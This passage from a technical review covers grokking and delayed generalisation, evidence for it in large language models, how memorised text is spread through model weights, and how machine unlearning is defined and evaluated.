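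When noise features are clearly fewer than examples, the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of the core feature, so a core feature ten times weaker makes the delay ten times longer. Weight decay isn't needed, and in this model it hinders generalisation by slowing the growth of $u$ and $v$, which have to become large to make up for the weak core feature. In an experiment with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 360 noise features, the model reached 95% test accuracy without weight decay, but never did with a weight decay of 0.001.

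The model leaves out how networks build features when they grok. Its core feature is present from the start and only needs strengthening, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build its waves from arbitrary symbols.

### Predicting which model sizes grok

If grokking happens because memorising is faster than generalising, measuring the two speeds separately should show which networks will grok. Song and Ye tried this with small transformers on modular division. They timed memorisation on random labels containing as much information as the real training set, and timed generalisation on the division problems. Larger models were faster at both, but memorisation time fell more steeply with size, which would explain why only the larger models memorised first. Grokking should begin at the model size where the two times were equal.

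Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the predictions were consistently too high, typically by about 48%. This may be because the two processes interfere when they share a network, an effect that measuring them separately cannot capture. The error also varied with the training settings, so the method has to be recalibrated for each setting.

Song and Ye then extrapolated to larger primes, whose tables supply more training examples. More data make memorising slower, and their fitted curves implied that beyond a prime of about 168, with a wide uncertainty range of 149 to 193, no model of any size would grok consistently, meaning memorise first in all ten runs. They nevertheless found five cases of consistent grokking at the primes 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. These results support a limit, or something close to one, in the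 range they tested, but at a higher prime than they predicted.

These measurements support the idea of a race between memorisation and generalisation, but they do not explain why either takes as long as it does. They are compatible with circuit efficiency, feature learning and any other account in which memorisation has a head start.

### Which explanations conflict?

Leon suggests that many accounts of grokking may describe the same process at different levels. That is plausible for circuit efficiency and weight norm, since a network that replaces an inefficient circuit with an efficient one can use smaller weights. But these two accounts differ over cause and effect. In *Omnigrok*, shrinking weights cause generalisation, while in Varma and colleagues' account the change of circuit allows the weights to shrink.

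The experiments in which Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed count against the simplest form of both views. Changing the norm changed when the networks generalised, so it is more than a by-product. However, the networks generalised without a fall in the norm, so a fall is not necessary. Efficiency could still matter in those networks, because at a fixed norm a more efficient circuit produces higher scores and therefore a lower loss, so training tends to favour it.

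Explanations of grokking directly conflict over what it requires. Weight decay, feature learning and a drop to a critical norm have each been proposed, but none is always necessary. Networks have grokked without weight decay, and grokking occurs in ridge regression, where the features are fixed. Each of the three may still be the main cause of the delay in a particular setting.

The opposite effects of weight decay are easier to reconcile. Weight decay helps generalisation in ridge regression and modular addition, where the solution that generalises has smaller weights than the one that memorises. It hinders generalisation in Gning and Dohmatob's model, where using the weak core feature takes large weights. Both results fit Varma and colleagues' condition that weight decay favours generalisation only if the solution that generalises is the more efficient one. The accuracy curves can look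 much the same in either case, so the curves alone don't show whether stronger weight decay would shorten the delay or prevent generalisation altogether.

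## Does delayed generalisation occur in large language models?

Grokking is easy to recognise in a small network trained repeatedly on the same few thousand examples, because there is a clear moment when the network has fitted them. Large language models rarely have such a moment, because they see most of their data only about once during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss on a passage is usually recorded before the model has trained on that passage, so the training loss behaves much like a test loss.

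The training text is also very mixed. A model may predict software licences well early on and still be improving at chemistry when training ends, and the average loss doesn't show this difference. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, point out that the loss on a passage can also settle before the model has trained on that passage, because other text has already taught it enough. Finally, people mostly test large models on tasks such as maths problems, and the training text contains no matching set of examples that a model could have fitted first.

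### What would count as grokking?

To show grokking, a study has to identify a set of training items and show that the model had fitted them while it still did badly on unseen items of the same kind. It also has to show that accuracy on the unseen items rose much later and stayed up, since a brief rise on a small test set may be noise. When Ootani judged addition networks by their best score in about 150 tests of 30 questions each, four runs seemed to beat the limit set by their training data. They no longer did when judged only by their final scores.

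*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that researchers also consider an effect more "grokking-like" when test performance jumps abruptly. Abruptness is weaker evidence of grokking than the delay, because it depends heavily on how the answers are scored.

By this standard, small transformers trained on artificial facts grok. Studies of models trained on ordinary text have found only weaker kinds of delayed generalisation.

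### Two-step questions

Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer can learn to combine facts like this without writing out the intermediate step. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 facts and about 274,000 two-step questions with their answers.

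After about 14,000 steps, the network answered over 99% of its training items correctly, but its accuracy on unseen two-step questions had never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. This result meets every part of the standard, although the network was small and the facts were artificial.

One explanation is circuit efficiency. Memorising requires a network to store the 40,000 facts and the 274,000 answers, but combining facts requires at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items, because the network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of two-step questions per fact from 7 to 18, the delay disappeared, and the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping this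 ratio fixed did not have this effect. They conclude that the mix of data determines the delay, whereas earlier explanations had proposed that the amount does.

The two-copy arrangement also limits which facts the network can combine. Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the facts out of all two-step training questions, so the network saw them only on their own. It never learned to combine these facts, even after two million training steps, apparently because nothing in training had led it to store them in the upper layers. After long training, however, it could compare the ages of entities whose facts it had seen only on their own. The network looks up both ages in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact for this task.

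A looped transformer runs its input through the same layers several times, so it can use a single copy of a fact for both steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that such networks can learn to combine facts seen only on their own in training, which ordinary transformers failed to do. The looped networks first fitted the training data, after roughly 100 passes through it. They then generalised to new combinations of facts they had already seen combined with others, and only much later to the facts seen on their own. This last stage took about 7,000 passes with two loops and 2,000 with four.

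*DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain looped transformer was still far from perfect, especially on isolated facts. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier work by Yao and colleagues reached nearly 100% accuracy on such questions by training the model to write out the intermediate step.

A late rise in accuracy does not prove that a network has learned to combine facts in general. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that share weights between layers. They added two-step questions that used the otherwise isolated facts only as the second step. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the middle layers did not contain the intermediate answer ("Michelle" in the example above). The researchers call this "fake grokking". These networks could later memorise new facts but not combine them with old ones.

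Even the networks that found the intermediate answer could use a new fact straight away only as the first step, not as the second. When He and colleagues supplied training questions that used the isolated facts in both positions, the network learned the same method within 300,000 steps, compared with about a million by grokking. Waiting for grokking therefore made up for the lack of richer data, but gave no better result.

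### Checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model

Li and colleagues looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through only a few of its many expert sub-networks. They measured the loss on 10,000 training passages in each of four domains (maths, code, common sense and a specialised scientific subject), using ten copies of the model saved during pretraining. Passages settled at a low loss at different times, and test scores in a domain began to improve steadily only after many of its passages had settled. Maths and code needed more settled passages than the other domains. The model had not fitted most of its data at any point, so they describe "local" grokking in separate groups of items.

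Their definition of "memorised" is too loose to establish even that. A passage counted if its loss stayed below a limit and close to its final value, and they chose the limits so that 20 to 25% of passages qualified before the last copy. In one domain they tried limits between 1.5 and 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model gives the right token a typical probability of $e^{-1.5}$, or 22%, and at 2.0 only 14%. The model could not have reproduced such passages, although it predicted them fairly well.

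The evidence for a sudden improvement on the test questions is also weak. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly, then matched each group to training passages on similar topics. This grouping guarantees a jump in every group's accuracy, whatever the model learned. They also gave each copy of the model brief extra training before testing it, so the scores do not reflect pretraining alone.

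Their measurements of the experts are more informative. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, related passages went through increasingly similar sequences of experts, which suggests that the model was still reorganising how it processed them. Pairs of one maths passage and one code passage showed no such trend. Two measures of these sequences correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value. But the correlations were calculated from at most ten copies of the model, and quantities that change steadily throughout training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

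### Grammar in early pretraining

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained small language models for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens of web text and tested them on pairs of sentences such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model is right about a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

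For each pair, the researchers picked out the phrase that shows the difference, here "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either version appeared word for word in the training text, the pair counted as exposed. They then measured how much later the unexposed pairs reached 80% accuracy. These are the lags in three runs of a model with 60 million weights:

| Type of grammar | Lag in training steps |
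|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this sketch"), set 1 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles ("went", "gone") | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences such as "There is soon to be a cat" | 500, 400, 400 |

For five of the six sets, the lag in at least two runs was longer than random regrouping of the pairs could explain. Models with 35 million and 130 million weights generally showed the same order. The six sets were selected from a collection of 67. The selection did not require a lag, but it left out grammar that the model learned very early or not at all, so the results cannot show how common a lag is.

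Random regrouping also can't show that exposure caused the lag. Phrases that occur on the web probably contain more common words, which may make them easier for reasons other than exposure. A pair counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if only after the model had begun to get the pair right.

The study does not show grokking because the models had not finished fitting their training data. Their training loss was still dropping, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, and they reached only 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs. The study does show that models can handle familiar phrases a few hundred steps before they handle unfamiliar ones that follow the same rule. Muckatira and colleagues fairly describe this as an analogue of grokking.

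### The plateau before facts

Language models can also show no visible progress for a long period before they learn any facts about individuals. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million weights on invented biographies like those that Allen-Zhu and Li used to measure capacity. They tested the model on wordings that were not in its training data, so memorising the training sentences would not be enough.

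The model first learned how common each answer was in the whole population. For example, it might have learned which universities were popular, but not which one each person had attended. Its performance then stayed at that level for a time nearly proportional to the number of people before it began to learn individual facts.

During the plateau, the model's attention layers were learning to carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the answer. To test how much this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model skipped it. Showing the model some people more often than others also shortened the plateau, but the model then learned the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group of people first and then on everyone avoided much of the trade-off.

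As in modular addition, useful parts of the network form while performance appears stuck. This differs from delayed generalisation because, during the plateau, the model had not yet learned the facts about the people in its training data, so it had nothing to generalise from.

### All-or-nothing scores

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score answers. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens of ordinary text. They tested whether it could find a random string in its prompt and copy the string's last six tokens. Training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

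An answer counted only if the model copied all six tokens of the ending. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it copies all six in $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of cases. At 90% per token, it copies all six in 53% of cases. A steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement with continuous measures, but accepted that some real jumps might exist. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) partly answers them. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, performance began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level,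 even when measured by the probability of the right answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

The grammar results show how much the choice of measure can matter. On the first determiner set, accuracy rose from 17% at step 200 to 70% at step 500 and 90% at step 2,000. The average difference in log-probability between the right and wrong sentences rose from −2.34 to 0.23 and then to 3.12. Most of the rise in accuracy came as this difference crossed zero, but the difference kept growing steadily afterwards.

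This objection applies to how sudden an improvement is, and much less to whether it is late. In the original modular arithmetic experiments, the loss on held-out examples also fell long after the network had fitted its training data. The two-step experiments scored training and test questions the same way, so a gap between 99% and 9% is hard to attribute to the scoring.

A different problem with the copying study is that training loss on ordinary text doesn't show whether a model has fitted the examples of copying in that text. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a measure of how well the model uses earlier context, which levelled off after about 1.85 billion tokens. But using context to predict ordinary text is a different task from copying random strings. Their results show that a skill can appear after the overall loss has flattened, but not that the model had first memorised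 examples of it.

Other authors also use "grokking" more broadly, as Morris and colleagues did when they applied it to models whose capacity was full. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training a model for much longer could move it from memorisation to "understanding" without more data, and presents this as relevant to the shortage of human-written text. The evidence it cites for grokking comes from small algorithmic tasks.

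Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in 2025 that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed, and that the effect usually weakens as datasets grow. The later grammar study doesn't overturn that judgement. The two-step experiments suggest that, in large models, generalisation is most likely to be delayed for facts that the training text states but rarely combines with other facts. For such facts, though, an ordinary transformer may never generalise, however long it trains.

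## Where in the weights are memorised items and general rules held?

In a small network that has learned modular addition, researchers can identify the units that carry out the general rule. Two groups have reached nearly opposite conclusions about where large language models hold memorised text. One found recitation so closely linked to ordinary language ability that it doubted any particular weights were responsible. The other ranked the components of a few weight matrices by a single statistic and deleted the low-ranked ones. The model then stopped reciting nearly all the passages it had memorised but could still reason about as well as before.

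### Earlier searches

Early work on image classifiers suggested that memorised items are held in the last few layers. For mislabelled images, Baldock and colleagues (2021) could read the network's answer from a layer's internal values only near the end of the network. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this by altering the layers. They trained classifiers on photos, 10% of which had wrong labels, then reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled photos. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorised, so the rest of the network must have held them.

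Maini and colleagues also switched off units one by one, most important first, until the network changed its answer for a given photo. For mislabelled photos, this took about a third as many units as for correctly labelled ones, often only about five, and these units were scattered over many layers.

Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, compared the proposed locations by using each to guide removal. They reset the chosen weights and retrained them on the retain set. Resetting the last layers left accuracy on the forget set too high unless they reset almost the whole network, while resetting the first layers often reduced accuracy on new photos. They got better results by choosing units throughout the network according to how strongly each affected the forget set. Resetting 16% of the weights this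 way brought accuracy on the forget set within 2.9 percentage points of the retrained reference's. When they instead chose the same number of units in each layer at random, the gap was 8.6 points. The location therefore matters, but it depends on the items and does not correspond to a particular layer.

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing to find where language models hold facts. The method starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restore the original internal values in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. On average, restoring the early-to-middle MLP layers had the largest effect, so they edited facts there.

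Tracing does not explain why these edits worked. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and found many of them outside the layers that Meng and colleagues edited. Editing layer 6 still replaced the old answer almost every time. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can therefore change a model's answer even when it is made somewhere other than where tracing finds the fact. Similarly, the effects of deleting weights may not show where text is stored.

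### Passages injected into Pythia

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) started from saved copies of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and continued the training in two versions. Both versions received the same text, but one also received passages published after the original data were collected, so any difference in recall must come from those passages.

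Huang and colleagues found that a model had to see a passage repeatedly to recall it. After a single exposure, in a batch of 128 training sequences, a model with 6.9 billion weights could reproduce at most 12 tokens of a passage on average, and about five if the passage's tokens had been shuffled. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, in which a single passage makes up an even smaller share. Huang and colleagues also inspected passages that Pythia seemed to have memorised from very few copies. These were filled-in templates, variants of more common text, or patterns such as number sequences that a model can continue without having seen them.

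Memorisation also improved with general ability. Copies of a model saved later in training memorised longer stretches from the same number of exposures, and most copies memorised ordinary prose better than shuffled prose. If a model simply attached each passage to a distinctive string of tokens, shuffled prose should have been at least as easy to memorise, because its token combinations are rarer.

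Researchers tested what recitation depends on by replacing the internal values at one token of the prompt, in one layer, with values from unrelated text, then checking whether the model still produced the next memorised token. For many tokens, it did so whichever values were replaced. These tokens depended instead on nearby words within the passage, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one, and no single internal state encoded the whole passage.

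In another experiment, Huang and colleagues copied internal values from a model that had memorised the passages into a twin that had not. The twin could already predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens. For the rest, copying values at a single layer could make it produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the twin used its own weights for that layer's computation, so weights learned from ordinary text were enough for those transfers. In a few low layers only about 30% still worked, so these layers probably store some of the memorised information. Both models had only 160 million weights.

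Huang and colleagues concluded that memorised text is intertwined with general language ability and would be very difficult to remove without harming the model.

### Why memorised items look flat on average

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied this question using curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier research had found that memorised items have high curvature. Recognition of one exact string is easily disrupted, so a small change to the weights involved can sharply raise the loss on that string. One might therefore look for memorised content in the directions of highest curvature.

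The order reverses when curvature is averaged over many items, because each memorised item has its own sharp direction. Suppose a model has trained on 1,000 passages. One direction matters only for a single memorised passage, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the other 999, so its average is 0.1. A second direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is 1, ten times higher.

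Calculating curvature in full would require a number for every pair of weights in the model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the activations $a$, which are the values entering the matrix, and the gradients $g$, which give the effect on the loss of a slight change in each value coming out.
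2. Average the products of these values to form two covariance matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$. $A$ records which inputs tend to be active together, and $G$ does the same for the gradients.
3. Split each covariance matrix into its eigenvectors, which are independent directions, each with a strength. Call the directions of $A$ $v_j$, with strengths $\mu_j$, and those of $G$ $u_i$, with strengths $\lambda_i$. Each pair defines one component of $W$, which reads its input along $v_j$ and writes its output along $u_i$. Its size is $C_{ij}=u_i^\top W v_j$ and its estimated average curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
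4. Rank the components by curvature and keep them from the top down until they make up a chosen share of the total. Delete the rest and rebuild the matrix:

$$W_{\text{new}}=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{kept}} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top.$$

If the strengths are 10 and 1 for $G$ and 5 and 1 for $A$, the four components have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1, which add up to 66. The first component has 76% of the total, so it is enough to keep at least 60%. Keeping at least 80% requires the second component as well.

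None of these steps requires a list of memorised passages. The gradients come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so the text needs no labels either.

Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text activated the flat directions more strongly than other text did. In layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth of the ranking 26% more strongly than memorised passages did. Both kinds of text activated directions at both ends of the ranking, but to different degrees.

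### What the edit removed

The edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of the model's 32, and kept 60% of the total curvature in each. Merullo and colleagues tested it on 500 passages from the training data that the original model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. They also tested it on 512 famous quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. The quotations were not used to set up the edit.

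Two other methods served as comparisons. BalancedSubnet uses a list of memorised passages to learn which weights to switch off. A simpler edit, based on singular value decomposition, ranks the components of a matrix by size and ignores curvature.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
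| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Size-based edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

A perplexity of 19 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The curvature edit raised perplexity by a fifth, which made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The size-based edit did about as well on this model, so the curvature ranking was not essential to the result. In a model with 1 billion weights, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotations intact compared with 39.6% for the size-based edit.

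In sample outputs, the edited 7-billion-weight model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. But it got stuck repeating "toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, and it placed the Dursleys' house from *Harry Potter* in London.

Exact recitation is easy to disrupt because a single wrong token means a passage no longer counts as recited. The edited model reproduced at least three-quarters of the text correctly for only 8.8% of the training passages, so most of its outputs were not near misses. But one early mistake can change everything after it, so even a very different output may begin with a small error. When Merullo and colleagues varied where the prompts began and ended, the average length of exact recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memorised text completely.

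### Facts, sums and reasoning

The same edit affected other abilities to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recall of facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rare kinds. It fell by 78% relative to the original model for naming a company's chief executive, but changed by only a few points for naming a country's largest city. The ranking from rare to common is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The pattern still fits the argument about averages, because many passages use a common fact and each adds to the average curvature of the directions that support it.

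BalancedSubnet did much less damage here. It kept 98% of the original accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, while the curvature edit kept 83%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it kept 90%, compared with 66%. The loss of facts therefore seems to result from suppressing memorised text in general, including text that nobody has listed. However, models edited with BalancedSubnet often produced nonsense in place of the suppressed passages.

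The damage to mathematics is harder to interpret, because arithmetic is a skill. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original and reached the figures 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of exam questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised its sums, or that it calculates with precise directions in its weights that few other tasks use.

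Average curvature cannot distinguish between these two explanations because it reflects how widely the sampled text relies on a component. A rule that only a few passages need can score as low as a memorised sentence, and a sentence repeated often enough could score as high as a rule. The ranking therefore orders content by how widely it is used, which only partly matches the distinction between rules and memorised items.

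### Wrong labels and the limits of the method

The distinction is clearer in image classifiers, because researchers can include labels that a network can only memorise. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised, then edited its first and last MLP layers.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels reproduced | 81.6% | 3.5% |
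| True class given for the same photos | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new photos | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The network had evidently learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled photos correctly, but the memorised labels overrode what it had learned. Memorising weights interfere with the general circuit in modular addition in much the same way. The edited network still did worse on new photos than a network trained only on correct labels, which reached 77.2%. In further runs, stronger weight decay generally separated memorised images from the others more sharply.

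The method ranks components without memorisation labels. However, Merullo and colleagues found the best layers to edit by trying many combinations and checking each against passages known to be memorised, so a developer without such passages would not know which layers to choose.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, confirmed how much the layer matters. They used an image network small enough that they could calculate each layer's curvature matrix exactly. Its training data included 500 images of noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so directions of highest curvature in the first layer, the network remained almost as accurate as before on real photos but recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated recognition of the noise images from accuracy on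 real photos.

In the experiment with mislabelled photos, the result also depended on the photos used to measure curvature. When all of them were correctly labelled, the sharpest directions across the whole network favoured the true task. When the sample included mislabelled photos, the separation broke down for the network as a whole, though it remained in some individual layers. Getting the clearer result therefore requires already knowing which labels are wrong.

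One of their measurements also fits poorly with the argument about averages. As expected, real photos contributed mostly to the sharp directions and noise images to the flat ones. But mislabelled and correctly labelled photos contributed in a constant ratio from the sharp directions to the flat ones. A mislabelled photo of a frog still looks like other photos of frogs, which may be why mislabelled photos don't have their own flat directions.

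Bernstein and colleagues also worked out a simple linear case. Each example has $r$ useful features and $d$ random "barcode" features, which help to identify that example but say nothing about labels in general. A model trained on $n$ examples with partly wrong labels will use the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights afterwards lowers the expected squared error on new examples by

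$$\text{variance of the label noise}\times\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}.$$

With 1,000 examples, 10 useful features and 500 barcode features, the reduction is about 1.02 times the variance of the noise. In a real network, however, nobody can see which features are barcodes, and an edit has to find them by their low curvature. That fails for weak useful features. If a useful feature's variance is less than

$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

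times that of a barcode feature, or 1.71 times in this example, its direction blends into the barcodes, and the edit deletes both. Rare facts and arithmetic in OLMo-2 may have been lost for a similar reason.

### Can both findings hold?

Huang and colleagues found that a model recites using many of the mechanisms it ordinarily uses, while Merullo and colleagues looked for components that matter more for recitation than for other tasks. Reciting a passage can require both general and more specialised weights. If the general weights supply the predictable words and the specialised weights supply the surprising ones, damaging the specialised weights will stop an exact recitation even though they held only part of the passage. Merullo and colleagues think that memorisation is probably spread widely through the model.

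The curvature results also support part of Huang and colleagues' warning, since the edit raised perplexity and made the model worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. But logical reasoning hardly changed, which is evidence against the broader expectation that general ability as a whole must suffer.

Two later studies of language models found similar patterns. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much each of Pythia's weights contributes to learning a passage during training on it. The contributions were spread over the whole model but peaked in the lower layers, where Huang and colleagues had also found signs of storage. For passages with many copies in the training data, training on other text and weight decay kept undoing what those layers had learned, which helps explain why the model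 needs repetition to memorise such passages.

Eichin and colleagues then set the most influential weights to zero. Zeroing about 2 in every 100,000 weights was enough to stop a 1-billion-weight model from reciting the 64 memorised passages they tested. The loss on comparable text rose by less than 0.1. Most of these weights were in attention layers, although the MLP layers had shown the strongest signs of learning the passages.

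In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) deleted attention heads, the units within an attention layer that separately carry information between tokens. They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, having identified them as unnecessary for predicting Wikipedia text. The model then recited 473 passages instead of 5,540, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.1 to 9.2. Removing 729 heads at random suppressed recitation even more, but raised perplexity to 147. When they used a different benchmark to choose the heads, they removed a different set of 558, and the number of recited passages still fell to 1,133. Such different deletions would be unlikely to work so well if one small group of heads held the passages. They tested the pruned models only on the benchmark used to choose the heads, so the deletions may have caused unnoticed harm to factual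 recall or arithmetic.

Eichin and colleagues could stop Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights from reciting memorised passages by disabling a single attention head. One head is unlikely to have stored all those passages. It more probably helped the model retrieve them, and if so, disabling it would leave much of the memorised text in the other weights.

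## What does removing learned content mean, and how is removal tested?

Disabling one attention head can stop a model from reciting text that its other weights still hold. This may be enough for a company that only wants its chatbot to stop printing song lyrics, but not for someone who wants the effect of their personal records removed from the weights. A developer who wants to remove all knowledge of making weapons from a model has a different problem, because the model may have learned the subject from documents that nobody has listed.

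### Untraining and concept removal

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "unlearning" for two problems with different solutions. They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes, all of which a model classifies correctly. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the remaining training data contains many circles but few stars.

Untraining should produce the model that would have resulted from training on all the other shapes. That model still recognises the two circles, because it learned to recognise circles from the remaining ones. It gets the star wrong, because it had too few other stars to learn from. Concept removal should produce a model that never trained on any circle or star, so it fails on all of them, including those outside the forget set.

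Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training set, $S$ the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ every training example of the concept. The targets are

$$A(D\setminus S)\ \text{ for untraining}\qquad\text{and}\qquad A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})\ \text{ for concept removal.}$$

In concept removal, the forget set is usually a sample of $S^{\text{full}}$, so the unlearning method has to generalise from those examples to the rest. If the forget set contains all of $S^{\text{full}}$, the two targets are the same.

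How much untraining should change a model depends on how much the forget set influenced it. Untraining an ordinary cat photo should leave the model almost unchanged, while untraining the cat photo labelled "chair" should make it forget only that label. If a memorised photo also helped the model classify similar unusual photos, untraining it should lower accuracy on those too. Removing the concept "cat" would require a large change whichever photo was used.

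Confusing untraining with concept removal leads to false expectations. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods worked when researchers listed every corrupted example but failed badly when they listed only some. In another case, a model stopped producing a target sentence but still produced paraphrases of it. The method failed at concept removal, though it may have succeeded in untraining the sentence.

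### The formal standard

Because training involves randomness, the formal definition of untraining compares probabilities. Let $U$ be the unlearning method, which receives the trained model, the forget set and the training data. It meets the standard if, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta,$$
$$\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta.$$

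In words, the method must produce any given kind of weights about as often as retraining from scratch would. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small extra difference. For example, if $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0$ and 20% of retrained references have weights in $R$, the unlearning method must produce weights in $R$ between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. If both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, nobody could tell from the weights whether a model came from retraining or from the unlearning method. For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues replace $S$ with $S^{\text{full}}$ in the retrained reference and leave open how to measure closeness.

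Developers can rarely check this for a large language model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, note that retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outside auditors often cannot get the training data.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a definition for single facts that does not refer to retraining. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could work out from general knowledge. A method has removed the fact if the resulting weights would have been no different, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. With $\theta$ for the original weights and $Y$ for the answer, the condition is

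$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

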